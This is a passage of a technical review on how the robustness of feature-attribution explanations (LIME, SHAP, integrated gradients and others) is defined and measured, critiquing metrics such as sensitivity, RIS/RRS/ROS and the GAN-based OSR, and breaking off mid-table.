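The model causes the jump in the tree example, but the explanation method can also cause one. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. For tabular data, LIME has an optional step that sorts each feature's values into bins. Two inputs that fall into all the same bins get the same explanation, while two inputs on either side of a bin edge may get completely different ones, however close they are and however smooth the model is. If a bin edge lies at 3, the inputs with 2.99 and 3.01 could again produce a very large ratio.

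Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how much an explanation can change, with separate factors for these influences. The limit applies to methods such as occlusion and SHAP, which compute the model's output with some features removed and combine the results into scores. Most models can't run with features missing, so the method has to fill the gaps by using fixed baseline values, averaging over values from the data as a whole (marginal filling), or averaging over values that are likely given the remaining features (conditional filling).

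Lin and colleagues assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous everywhere, with constant L, and that its output never exceeds B in size. For d features, they show that

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖₂ ≤ g × h × ‖x − x′‖₂

The factor g equals L for baseline or marginal filling and L + 2BM for conditional filling, where M limits how fast the likely values of the missing features change as the other features change. The factor h depends on how the method combines the outputs. It is 2√d for SHAP and occlusion, and √d for RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature is present.

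With baseline filling, the argument for SHAP and occlusion takes three steps:

1. Remove the same features from x and x′ and fill the gaps with the same values. The filled inputs are no further apart than x and x′ were, so their outputs differ by at most L‖x − x′‖.
2. Each score is a difference between two such outputs, or an average of such differences. It can therefore change by at most 2L‖x − x′‖.
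3. There are d scores. If each changes by at most this amount, the distance between the two explanations is at most √d times as large.

For the model 3a + b, L is √10, or about 3.2, so the limit allows the explanation to change up to about 8.9 times as fast as the input. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives the scores (3a, b), which change at most 3 times as fast as the input. The gap between the limit and the actual rate can be much wider for images, since h is 56 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too high. The theorem gives no limit for the tree, because a model whose output jumps has no finite L.

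With conditional filling, the data can also make explanations unstable. When the features are independent, M is 0. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99, the formula in the paper gives an M of about 5. If the model's output is a probability, B is 1 and g is about L + 10. Even a very smooth model could then have unstable explanations, because a small change in one feature greatly changes which values of the other are likely.

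The theorem gives only an upper limit, so dividing an observed score by L does not isolate the method's share. A method that scores every feature zero is perfectly stable on any model. To exclude such cases, Lin and colleagues consider methods that always score a feature between the smallest and the largest effect that adding it can have. For every such method whose scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs, h is exactly 2√d. They conclude that the robustness of explanations "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

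Their experiments support a link between L and the stability of Shapley scores. When they trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that encourages a smaller L, the scores became more stable under input changes on a wine-quality dataset and on MNIST. The stability of gradient methods depends instead on the model's curvature, so a model with a small L can still have unstable gradients.

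A single L for all possible inputs is a harsh requirement, since one steep region anywhere raises it. Khan and colleagues replace it with a probability over pairs of inputs from the data. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for pairs at most r apart,

P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ ) ≥ 1 − α

They define the astuteness of an attribution method in the same way, as the probability that two inputs at most r apart have explanations that differ by no more than λ times the distance between the inputs. For SHAP with Euclidean distance, they prove that astuteness at λ = 2√d × L is at least 1 − β, where β is at least as large as α. If the model meets its condition for 95 percent of nearby pairs, the share of pairs for which the explanations are guaranteed to meet theirs is 95 percent or lower. It can be lower because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where the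 model may be less smooth. For RISE, they prove a result only for models that meet the condition for every nearby pair.

Khan and colleagues trained one four-layer network with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, one with a weak limit and one with none. Explanations of the more constrained networks reached full astuteness at smaller values of λ. They also compared measured astuteness with the guaranteed minimum for seven datasets, four kinds of classifier and three attribution methods. The measured value was higher on average in all 84 combinations, by between 0.003 and 0.761, so the minimum is often a poor estimate of the measured value.

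Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to divide the change in the explanation itself. Their method follows the path from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does, and at each point t shares out the change in the model's output among the features. With wᵢ for feature i's share and f′(t) for the rate at which the output changes along the path, a small change to the input alters the feature's score by approximately

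∫₀¹ [ wᵢ(t) Δf′(t) + Δwᵢ(t) f′(t) ] dt

The term with Δf′, the model response, comes from the output changing differently along the path. The term with Δwᵢ, the weight variation, comes from dividing the output differently among the features. Myana and colleagues describe the limit on the model response as the change a faithful method should reflect, and the weight variation as additional change that the weighting introduces. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the shares more equal and lowers the limit on the weight variation.

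This split doesn't isolate the method's contribution. The shares are computed from the model's gradients, so if the model itself switches from relying on a to relying on c, most of that change will appear as weight variation. At a very high temperature, every feature gets an equal share and the weight variation disappears, but the explanation no longer distinguishes between features. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and choose the temperature by experiment, because the Lipschitz constants in their formula are generally impossible to compute for deep networks.

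Results on chest X-rays also suggest that the effects of the model and the explanation method on stability can't be treated separately. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that were almost equally accurate. InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps with a method called LayerCAM, but with Grad-CAM++ its score dropped by 17.3 percent and DenseNet201 scored highest. If a stability score were a model factor multiplied by a method factor, the same model would be the most stable under every method.

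### What is the explanation for?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated the objection when they asked whether explanations should be robust if the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise. The object matters for every input, but different noisy pixels matter for different inputs, and it is unclear whether an explanation should include those pixels.

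Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model may want an exact trace from the output back to the input, including noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it represents needs to know which aspects of the input the model uses consistently across nearby inputs. For this second purpose, they think an explanation should be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more robust.

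For the tree, these purposes call for different explanations. The scores in the table are right for debugging, including the jump between the two inputs. An explanation of the neighbourhood might average the scores, which gives 0.35 to a, −0.15 to b and 0.25 to c. The average correctly shows that all three features matter near the threshold, and it could be used for both inputs. But at b = 2.99 the tree never tests c, so a score of 0.25 for c misdescribes that decision.

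Stable explanations are also easier to learn from. Zhou and colleagues concede this despite their tree example, and their experiments show how badly people could err by generalising from one explanation. In one film review, a sentiment classifier's SHAP score for the word "memorable" was 0.48. A reader might expect more positive words to score at least as high, but only 3.1 percent did. A range covering 90 percent of their scores had to run from −0.01 to 1. The words came from different sentences, not from slightly altered copies of one, so the result shows that variable explanations can mislead people, but not that the explanations are unfaithful.

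Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, builds on the idea that explanations may be meant to reveal something about the world. Scientists and philosophers have long treated agreement between partly independent methods as evidence that a result is real, and Hancox-Li extends this to explanations. This notion of robustness is broader than stability under small input changes, because an explanation also loses support if equally accurate models give different explanations for the same data.

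Hancox-Li gives three reasons to worry when a slight change to the input alters the explanation. Measurements have limited precision, and their errors shouldn't determine which explanation people act on. People also expect a model to process similar inputs in similar ways, especially if the outputs match, so a sudden change casts doubt on the explanation. Finally, similar phenomena usually have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems.

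Ju and colleagues dispute the expectation about how models process neighbouring inputs, so citing it doesn't answer their objection. The other two reasons hold even if the explanation describes the model perfectly. If an instrument measures b only to within 0.05, readings of 2.99 and 3.01 may come from the same true value, and we learn little about the world from an explanation that depends on the difference.

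Hancox-Li also connects robustness to justification. Someone denied a higher credit limit is likely to take the explanation as a justification for the decision. People expect a justification to rest on a real pattern, for example that those who repaid past loans on time are more likely to repay the next one. Hancox-Li adds that real patterns matter even for some debugging. An exact trace of the model's calculations is enough to check that they work as expected, but a developer who wants to choose better features or decide what data to collect needs to know which patterns will persist.

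Under this defence, the model must be robust as well as the explanation method. Suppose a lender uses a tree like the one above and turns down two nearly identical applicants, one because of a and the other because of c. Both explanations may be accurate, but the applicants would still have good reason to object to the tree. Smoothing the explanations would make them look more like justifications but would also hide the arbitrary threshold from the people it affects.

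## How was the model's output written into the criterion?

One way to handle cases like the tree is to compare explanations only where the model's outputs agree. Ghorbani and colleagues had already discarded altered images that changed the label, but only as a rule for an attack. From 2020 onwards, researchers made the model's output part of the definition of robustness.

### Neighbours with the same output

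Bhatt and colleagues want explanations to be close if the inputs are near each other and the model's outputs are similar. They define the neighbourhood of an input x as

N(x) = {z in the dataset: ρ(x, z) ≤ r and f(z) = f(x)}

where ρ is a distance between inputs, r is a radius and f is the model. With g(x) for the explanation and D for a distance between explanations, maximum sensitivity is

μ(x) = max D(g(x), g(z)), over all z in N(x)

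Average sensitivity uses the same neighbourhood.

Their reason comes from the philosophy of science, where some argue that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. They conclude that explanations should be insensitive to changes in the input, especially if the output stays the same. The formula is narrower because it ignores every pair of inputs with different outputs.

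The meaning of the condition f(z) = f(x) depends on whether f returns a class label or a score. If f returns a label, the condition is only the loose same-label rule. If f returns a score, the condition excludes almost every real example, because two different records rarely get exactly the same score. The paper deals with classification, which suggests that f returns labels, but it also assumes that f is differentiable and subtracts one output from another, which makes sense only for scores.

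On either reading, the filter cannot raise maximum sensitivity, because it only removes neighbours from the comparison. A method that passed the older test will therefore pass this one. Average sensitivity can rise or fall, since the filter may remove the pairs whose explanations were most alike.

In their experiments, Bhatt and colleagues found the training examples within the radius of each test point and measured how far the explanations differed. They don't mention the output condition when they describe this procedure, so the results may include neighbours with different predictions. The table gives maximum sensitivity, where lower values mean more robust explanations. Shapley sampling estimates the same kind of score as SHAP, using random sampling instead of a weighted regression.

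| Method | Adult (incomes), r = 2 | Iris (flowers), r = 0.2 | MIMIC (hospital patients), r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.298 | 0.077 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.019 | 0.495 | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074 | 0.850 | 0.135 |
| SHAP | 0.060 | 0.310 | 0.006 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.191 | 0.477 | 0.083 |

A different method did best on each dataset. Integrated gradients did best on Adult but second worst on Iris. The two Shapley methods differ by a factor of about 14 on MIMIC. They explain the same model, so much of that gap probably comes from how they estimate the scores.

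Bhatt and colleagues also proposed lowering sensitivity by explaining an input with the average of its nearest neighbours' Shapley values, giving closer neighbours more weight. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.13 on Iris and from 0.47 to 0.31 on MIMIC. But this method chooses neighbours by distance alone, so a patient whom the model classifies as healthy could get an explanation built partly from patients for whom it predicted sepsis, the kind of mixing the output condition was meant to prevent.

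### A tolerance on the score

Exact equality is too strict for scores and too loose for labels, and a tolerance avoids both problems. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used one for text. They hold that a faithful explanation should not rank the words very differently for two inputs "that the model finds similar". For a text x, their test looks for the altered text x̃ that solves

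maximise D(m(x), m(x̃))
subject to |s(x) − s(x̃)| ≤ τ and ‖x − x̃‖₀ ≤ k

Here m(x) is the ranking of the words by importance, D is the difference between two rankings, and s(x) is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. The last term counts the replaced words, and each replacement must be a synonym of the original. For BERT, Yin and colleagues set k to 4 and τ to 0.1.

A tolerance and a same-label rule can disagree in both directions. With two classes, they treat these pairs as follows:

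| Probability of the original class, before and after | Same-label rule | Tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, then 0.95 | keeps the pair | keeps the pair |
| 0.98, then 0.52 | keeps the pair | discards the pair |
| 0.52, then 0.45 | discards the pair | keeps the pair |

A tolerance on probabilities is also much looser for confident predictions. If the gap between two logits doubles from 5 to 10, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995, so the pair passes easily even though the model's raw scores have changed a lot. Kiourti and colleagues later applied their margin to the logit instead.

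The search for x̃ works one word at a time:

1. Collect synonyms for each word by taking its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors and filtering out antonyms.
2. Begin with the word that the explanation ranks highest, and choose the synonym that changes the ranking most.
3. Continue down the ranking until four words have changed or the probability has moved by more than 0.1.
4. Compare the final ranking with the original by Spearman correlation.

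The search never differentiates the explanation, so it also works on LIME and occlusion, unlike the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. Yin and colleagues ran it on 200 texts from each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), news articles (AGNews) and business reviews (Yelp). They averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows the correlations for BERT. A higher correlation means a more stable explanation.

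| Method | SST-2 (average 19 words) | AGNews (36 words) | Yelp (120 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.832 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.798 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.761 | 0.793 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.351 | 0.457 | 0.569 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.390 | 0.559 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.392 | −0.254 |

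VaPGD, the paper's own method, shifts the word vectors in 50 small steps that lower the predicted class's score, then ranks the words by how far their vectors have moved. With a single step it would reduce to gradient saliency, which it beats by only 0.003 to 0.034.

Two sets of random scores would have an average rank correlation of zero, but the search tries many substitutions and picks the ones that change the ranking most, which pushes the result below zero. This selection also lowers the score of any method that gives different answers when run twice on the same text, as LIME does. LIME's score falls as the texts get longer, while integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all do best on Yelp, where four swaps alter only about 3 percent of the words. LIME scored 120 words from at most 800 samples, so its near-zero result on Yelp may be mostly sampling noise. Running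 LIME twice on each unaltered text would show how much of the result is due to noise.

Gradient times input does poorly for a different reason. For the sentence "A very funny movie.", it gave every word a score close to zero. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gradients were tiny and that positive and negative parts cancelled out when the gradients were multiplied by the word vectors. If scores are nearly equal, a trivial change can reorder them, which counts as instability under rank correlation.

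A person wouldn't consider some of the published pairs similar. In one news article, the search replaced "billion" with "trillion" and turned General Motors into "comprehensive motors". BERT's probability changed by 0.00, while the correlation for DeepLIFT dropped to 0.317. The model only had to distinguish business news from world news, so it may well have treated the two versions alike. In two other examples for BERT, the probability changed by 0.12 and 0.15, more than the stated limit. The search stops only after it passes the limit, which may be why these pairs were included.

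Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from the model or from the attribution method, but say they tried to ensure that the model's behaviour didn't change substantially within a pair. However, the tolerance controls only the model's output.

### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour differs. They object that the ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs, and that it leaves out the model's internal representations. When they restate the ratio, they include the condition that both inputs get the same label, which the original formulas lack.

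Their three replacements share a numerator, the relative change in the explanation. With e for the explanation of x and e′ for that of its neighbour x′, they are:

RIS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)
RRS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(L(x) − L(x′))/L(x)‖, ε)
ROS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

RIS, RRS and ROS stand for relative input, representation and output stability, although higher values mean less stability. L(x) is the internal representation and h(x) the logits. The outer maximum runs over neighbours of x with the same predicted label. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. ROS uses the absolute change in the logits, while the other two use relative changes, computed feature by feature.

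Relative changes let researchers compare methods whose scores differ in scale, but they exaggerate changes in small scores. If a feature's score goes from 0.001 to 0.003, its relative change is 200 percent, even if every other score is hundreds of times larger. If a score or feature is exactly zero, the fraction is undefined, and ε doesn't prevent this because it protects only against a small total.

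The same-label rule and Yin's tolerance are filters, which discard a pair if the outputs differ too much. RRS and ROS are ratios, which keep the pair but scale the result by how much the model's representation or output changed. With a tolerance of 0.1, a pair whose outputs differ by 0.099 counts in full and one whose outputs differ by 0.101 doesn't count at all, whereas ROS would treat the two almost identically. For the same difference between explanations, ROS gives a much worse score when the logits barely change than when they change a lot. Agarwal and colleagues combine the two approaches by applying the same-label filter before computing any ratio.

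Each of these criteria also limits the distance between inputs. Bhatt and colleagues use a radius, Yin and colleagues allow four synonyms, and Agarwal and colleagues add slight noise. Two unrelated photographs therefore need not share a heatmap, even if a classifier gives both a 99 percent chance of showing a dog. The output condition narrows the older requirement that similar inputs have similar explanations.

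### What the ratios reward

Suppose the explanation changes by 50 percent and the internal representation by 40 percent, but the logits change by 0.001. RRS is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and ROS is 0.5/0.001 = 500. The first row of the table shows this case with an input change of 2 percent. The second row differs only in the logits. The last row uses the model that outputs the larger of 3a + b and a + 3b, at the same two inputs as before. The two sums are its internal representation, and the attribution method is gradient saliency.

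| Case | Explanation | Input | Representation | Logits | RIS | RRS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside changes, output does not | 50% | 2% | 40% | 0.001 | 25 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Inside and output both change | 50% | 2% | 40% | 2 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Larger of 3a + b and a + 3b | 211% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0 | 150 | 300 | 2.11/ε |

ROS gives the worst score in the first case, where the model reached almost the same output by a different internal route. If the explanation changed because the route did, it deserves no penalty, yet its score is 2,000 times as bad as in the second case. When the logits don't change at all, the choice of ε determines the score. In the last row, ROS would be about 2,100 with an ε of 0.001 and about 210 with an ε of 0.01.

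RRS gives a sensible result in the first case but fails in the last, where both explanations are correct. The two sums change only slightly, from 4.03 and 4.01 to 4.01 and 4.03, but this reverses which one is larger. The distance between representations doesn't reflect this reversal, so RRS gives the correct explanations an even worse score than RIS does. A small change in the activations can still be a large change in how the model responds to its input.

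### How the three scores are related

Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds that link their three scores for a network with one hidden layer. Let h₁ be the activations of the hidden layer, h₂ the logits, and E the relative change in the explanation. The derivation is simplest if the relative change in a vector means the length of the change divided by the length of the vector. If we leave out ε, the scores for a single neighbour are

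RIS = E‖x‖ / ‖x − x′‖
RRS = E‖h₁(x)‖ / ‖h₁(x) − h₁(x′)‖
ROS = E / ‖h₂(x) − h₂(x′)‖

If the hidden layer has the Lipschitz constant L₁, its activations change by at most L₁‖x − x′‖. Dividing RIS by RRS cancels E, and inserting this limit gives

RIS ≤ L₁ × (‖x‖ / ‖h₁(x)‖) × RRS

In the same way, if L₂ limits how fast the logits change with the activations, then

RRS ≤ L₂ × ‖h₁(x)‖ × ROS

The factors depend only on x, so the bounds also hold for the maximum over all neighbours.

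Agarwal and colleagues print the first factor upside down, as ‖h₁(x)‖/‖x‖, although the previous line of their derivation leads to the version above. In a network with one input and one hidden unit that multiplies the input by 0.1, the input and the unit always change by the same percentage, so RIS equals RRS. L₁ is 0.1 and ‖x‖/‖h₁(x)‖ is 10, so the version above correctly gives RIS ≤ RRS. The printed version would wrongly make RIS at most a hundredth of RRS.

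The first bound has another problem. The actual formulas divide feature by feature, so a single hidden unit with an activation near zero can make the representation's relative change very large and RRS tiny, while RIS stays large. The bound holds if its factor is replaced with the largest entry of x divided by the smallest entry of h₁(x), both in absolute value, but this factor can be too large to be useful. The second bound holds even with feature-by-feature division.

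Where both bounds hold, ROS is the most demanding of the three measures, apart from constants, because an explanation with a low ROS must also have a fairly low RRS and RIS. The reverse does not follow, because a Lipschitz constant sets no lower limit on how much the output changes. An explanation can be stable relative to the input and still have a huge ROS if the logits barely change.

For a network trained on Adult, Agarwal and colleagues computed RIS and its bound for all seven methods and found no violations. Across methods, the bound was on average 233 percent higher than the measured value. The lack of violations doesn't confirm the printed formula, because a factor that is too large would also produce none. The upside-down factor is too large if the 100 hidden activations have a greater total length than the input.

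### Seven methods on three datasets

The main experiment used data tables from high-stakes settings. German Credit covers 1,000 bank clients, COMPAS covers 18,876 defendants, and Adult covers 48,842 people whose income the model classifies as above or below $50,000. For each table, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They drew 100 test points, made 50 altered copies of each, and explained the models' predictions for all of them with gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns random scores.

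They altered numerical features with normally distributed noise at a setting of 0.05. They write that they replaced each binary value with a random draw that had a 3 percent chance of being 1. Taken literally, this would turn almost every 1 into a 0. They wanted to disturb only a few values, so they may have flipped each value with a 3 percent probability instead.

No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on RRS and ROS, and Agarwal and colleagues report that it outperformed the other methods by 12.7 percent on average. Its advantage comes partly from the test setup. They set SmoothGrad's noise to 0.05, the same value they used to create the neighbours, so the explanations of an input and its neighbour average over largely the same region.

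For all methods, the median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS. This doesn't mean that explanations are more stable relative to the input, because the three denominators measure different things. If we multiplied all of a model's logits by 10, every predicted label would stay the same, but ROS would fall to a tenth of its value, as long as ε doesn't affect the denominator. Comparing attribution methods on the same score is safer.

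For the logistic regressions, the internal representation was the layer just before the softmax, which contains the logits. RRS therefore adds no information about these models' internals, and differs from ROS only in using relative changes. For the network, RRS uses the hidden layer. Agarwal and colleagues had shown in a toy example that neighbours with the same label can have very different hidden-layer representations.

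ROS also has a problem because it takes the maximum over neighbours. Among 50 random neighbours, a few may happen to have almost the same logits as the original. Their denominators are tiny, so one of them can determine the score even if its explanation changed no more than the others did. Testing more neighbours makes this more likely.

### How far the condition spread

By 2022, general guidance on evaluating explanations included the output condition. In their survey, Nauta and colleagues define continuity as the property that small variations in the input don't lead to large changes in the explanation when the model's response stays nearly identical. They also advise checking that the output has stayed the same before comparing explanations.

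In their 2025 framework, Dembinsky and colleagues treat a model together with its prediction as the thing to be explained. Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations, and two nearly identical inputs with different predictions count as different cases. Of the 19 papers that they group under neighbourhood continuity, some define neighbours by distance alone, others also require the same label, and some require similar logits. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with a same-label condition that the original formulas lack.

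The framework also covers attacks that change the prediction while keeping the explanation almost the same. An output filter can't detect this failure because it discards pairs whose outputs differ. A ratio doesn't detect it either, since its numerator is close to zero.

Counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have led to a different decision, need the condition for a more basic reason. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) give the example of a loan applicant who earns £50,000, is refused, and is told that £55,000 would have been enough. A second applicant who earns £50,100 and is also refused should get much the same advice. But if the model accepts the second applicant, the counterfactual has to describe what would have led to a refusal. The two explanations are then opposite by definition, so comparing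 them would not test robustness.

Jiang and colleagues survey four kinds of robustness. One is robustness to changes in the input, which accounts for 5 of the 35 methods in their table. More than half of the methods deal with changes to the model, such as retraining on new data. Some of these require the new model to give the original input the same prediction, which is again an output condition. One approach drops the limit on how far the model's parameters may move and requires only that the model behave similarly around the input. The criteria for attribution methods instead keep a limit on distance and add an output condition to it.

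The older demand is still in use. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), the axiom for small input changes limits only the distance between inputs. For model updates, however, the paper describes the requirement as stable explanations when the model's predictive behaviour changes only a little.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, evaluate methods that score each feature for its contribution to the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. They run a network repeatedly with random units or connections switched off and measure uncertainty as the variance of its outputs. Their version of RIS replaces the same-label rule with a condition on uncertainty. It starts from 50 altered copies of the input and keeps those whose uncertainty differs from the original's by less than 0.05.

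This tolerance is stricter for some tasks than for others. On handwritten digits, the uncertainty is the variance of a probability, which cannot exceed 0.25. A rise from 0.001 to 0.04 would pass, even though it is a fortyfold increase. The measured scores also varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation about 9 times the mean on a wine-quality dataset and about 22 times the mean on the digits.

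On the wine data, with random units switched off, SHAP had the best (lowest) RIS, at 4.5. Gradient-based methods scored between 24 and 26, and LIME scored 510. But when Schiller and colleagues ran the SHAP version repeatedly on the same wine, the feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.005. SHAP spread its feature scores almost evenly over the 11 features, with an entropy of 2.378 out of a possible 2.398. Nearly equal scores change little in relative terms, even when their order is random. An output filter can't correct for this, because the problem is in how the metric compares explanations.

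Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) go furthest from the original idea in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of all pairs of inputs with the same label. They describe the inputs as similar, but the formula sets no limit on the distance between them. They use the dataset's own labels where these exist and the model's predictions otherwise, so the score doesn't really set a condition on the model's output either. Two reviews labelled positive count as a pair even if the model classifies one as negative.

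On test sentences from SST-2, the score was 0.110 for BERT, 0.200 for the related model RoBERTa, and 0.006 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Sakib and colleagues interpret low values as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. But one positive review may praise the acting and another the music, and a correct explanation has to attribute the prediction to different words in each. We should expect low similarity from such pairs, even if the model treats both reviews the same way.

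They also paraphrased the sentences by replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, and BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095. Each sentence and its paraphrase really were similar, but the procedure computes the score separately for the originals and for the paraphrases, so it never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase.

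## What does a metric built on output similarity measure?

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues released Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), a metric built around the output condition. It is meant to expose weaknesses in an attribution method, not in the network that the method explains. In their view, a method's score should not depend on how well the network was trained or how easily small input changes alter its predictions.

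They also object that existing tests leave the noise level or the search radius to the tester.

### The definition

Let F_y(x) be the logit of the class y that the network predicts for an input x. Another input x̃ counts as similar to x if

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

The formula doesn't require x̃ to get the same label, but the accompanying text does. With g(x) for the explanation of x, the score is the expected Euclidean distance between explanations:

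OSR(x) = E ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂, over similar inputs x̃

Lower values mean a more robust method.

OSR is an expected value, so it depends on how often each neighbour comes up, which its definition doesn't specify. Kiourti and colleagues refer to an unknown true distribution of similar inputs, but knowing which inputs are similar doesn't determine how likely each one is. In practice, the program that generates the neighbours determines this. For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of 3a + b and a + 3b, and gradient saliency explains its output at a = 1.01 and b = 1. Neighbours with b greater than a have an explanation 2.83 away from the original, and those with a greater than b have the same explanation as the original. OSR is 1.41 if half the neighbours have b greater than a, and 0.28 if a tenth do.

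The condition also covers only the logit of the predicted class. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 8 and 2 for one input. If the logits for the other input are 8 and 7.9, the probability of the predicted class falls from 99.8 to 52 percent, yet the pair passes with a difference of zero. If they are 18 and 12, the probabilities stay the same, but the pair fails unless δ is at least 10.

### One generator for each image

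To produce similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns a random vector z into an image, and a discriminator D tries to tell generated images from real ones. The standard objective is

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Normally the real images are a varied collection, such as thousands of faces. Here they are copies of a single image, and each image under test gets its own GAN:

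1. Make about 1,500 copies of x to serve as the real images.
2. Feed the generator random vectors of 100 numbers, each of which it turns into an image.
3. Train the discriminator to output 1 for the copies and 0 for the generated images.
4. Run the generated images through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and compute one penalty for the logit and one for the class.
5. Adjust the generator to lower the sum of these penalties and its usual loss.

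A generator that returned x for every random vector would fool the discriminator perfectly. OSR would then be zero for any method that gives the same explanation each time it runs. The variety has to come from imperfect training and from the logit penalty, which pushes the images away from x:

L_y = |F_y(x) − F_y(G(z)) − δ| if F_y(x) − F_y(G(z)) < δ, and 0 otherwise

The table compares this penalty, with δ = 5, to one that would enforce the definition by penalizing only the part of a change that exceeds δ.

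| Change in the logit | Allowed by the definition? | Printed penalty | Penalty that enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3 | yes | 8 | 0 |
| None | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Falls by 3 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Falls by 5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Falls by 12 | no | 0 | 7 |

Kiourti and colleagues describe the term as penalising the distance between the two logits. As printed, the formula penalises an unchanged logit but not a drop of 12. It pushes the generator to lower the logit by at least δ, although δ is meant to be the maximum change. They report that the logits of their generated images stayed within δ and did not all lie close to the limit. This may be because the discriminator pulled the images towards x, or because the code differs from the formula.

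The class penalty has a similar problem, since its printed formula, −F(G(z)) log F(G(z)), contains neither the class y nor the original image. If F stands for probabilities, this is the entropy of the prediction, which is close to zero whenever the classifier is confident, even about the wrong class. If F stands for logits, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the logarithm is undefined for negative values. The formula may be a misprint, because the text describes a cross-entropy between the outputs for x and x̃, which would favour the original class.

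The loss doesn't include the distance limit ρ, and Kiourti and colleagues give no value for it, so the experiments don't enforce the second half of the definition. They argue that training on copies of x makes such a limit unnecessary. But they also observe that the generated images look like the original without necessarily being close to it in Euclidean distance, and that image quality declines as the logit moves further away.

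The generator has two advantages over simpler ways of making neighbours. Its images cover a wider range of distances from the original than noisy copies do, which all lie at nearly the same distance. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values), uniform noise of up to 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.6 that varies by only about 1 percent. The generator's training also never uses an explanation, so every attribution method can be tested on the same neighbours. An attack designed against one method lacks this advantage, because its images may be unusually hard for that method and easy for the others.

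Training one GAN takes about 46 seconds for 32×32-pixel images and about three minutes for 224×224-pixel images. At that rate, 1,000 of the larger images would take about 50 hours for each classifier.

### How much does a limit of 5 allow?

The paper's examples of generated images use δ = 5. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between their classes. If the predicted class's logit falls by 5 and a rival's stays the same, the odds in favour of the predicted class shrink by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

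With two classes, a prediction of 99.3 percent has odds of about 148 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 5 between the logits. If the prediction is less confident and only the higher logit falls, the label changes before that logit has fallen by the limit δ of 5. The same-class rule then already excludes every output that δ would exclude. For example, a prediction could fall from 99 percent to just over 50 percent and still count as similar.

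Kiourti and colleagues set a high limit to cover as many similar images as possible, and rely on the class penalty to prevent misclassification. This brings OSR close to the same-label condition already in Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity metric. A network that has barely begun training often has smaller logit gaps between classes, so a limit of 5 may exclude some neighbours for a well-trained network but none for a barely trained one.

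### Good and bad versions of the same network

The main experiment tests whether OSR's assessment of attribution methods depends on how good the network is. Kiourti and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of three image datasets, using the same settings but stopping one of each pair after one or two passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
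|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 69.0% |
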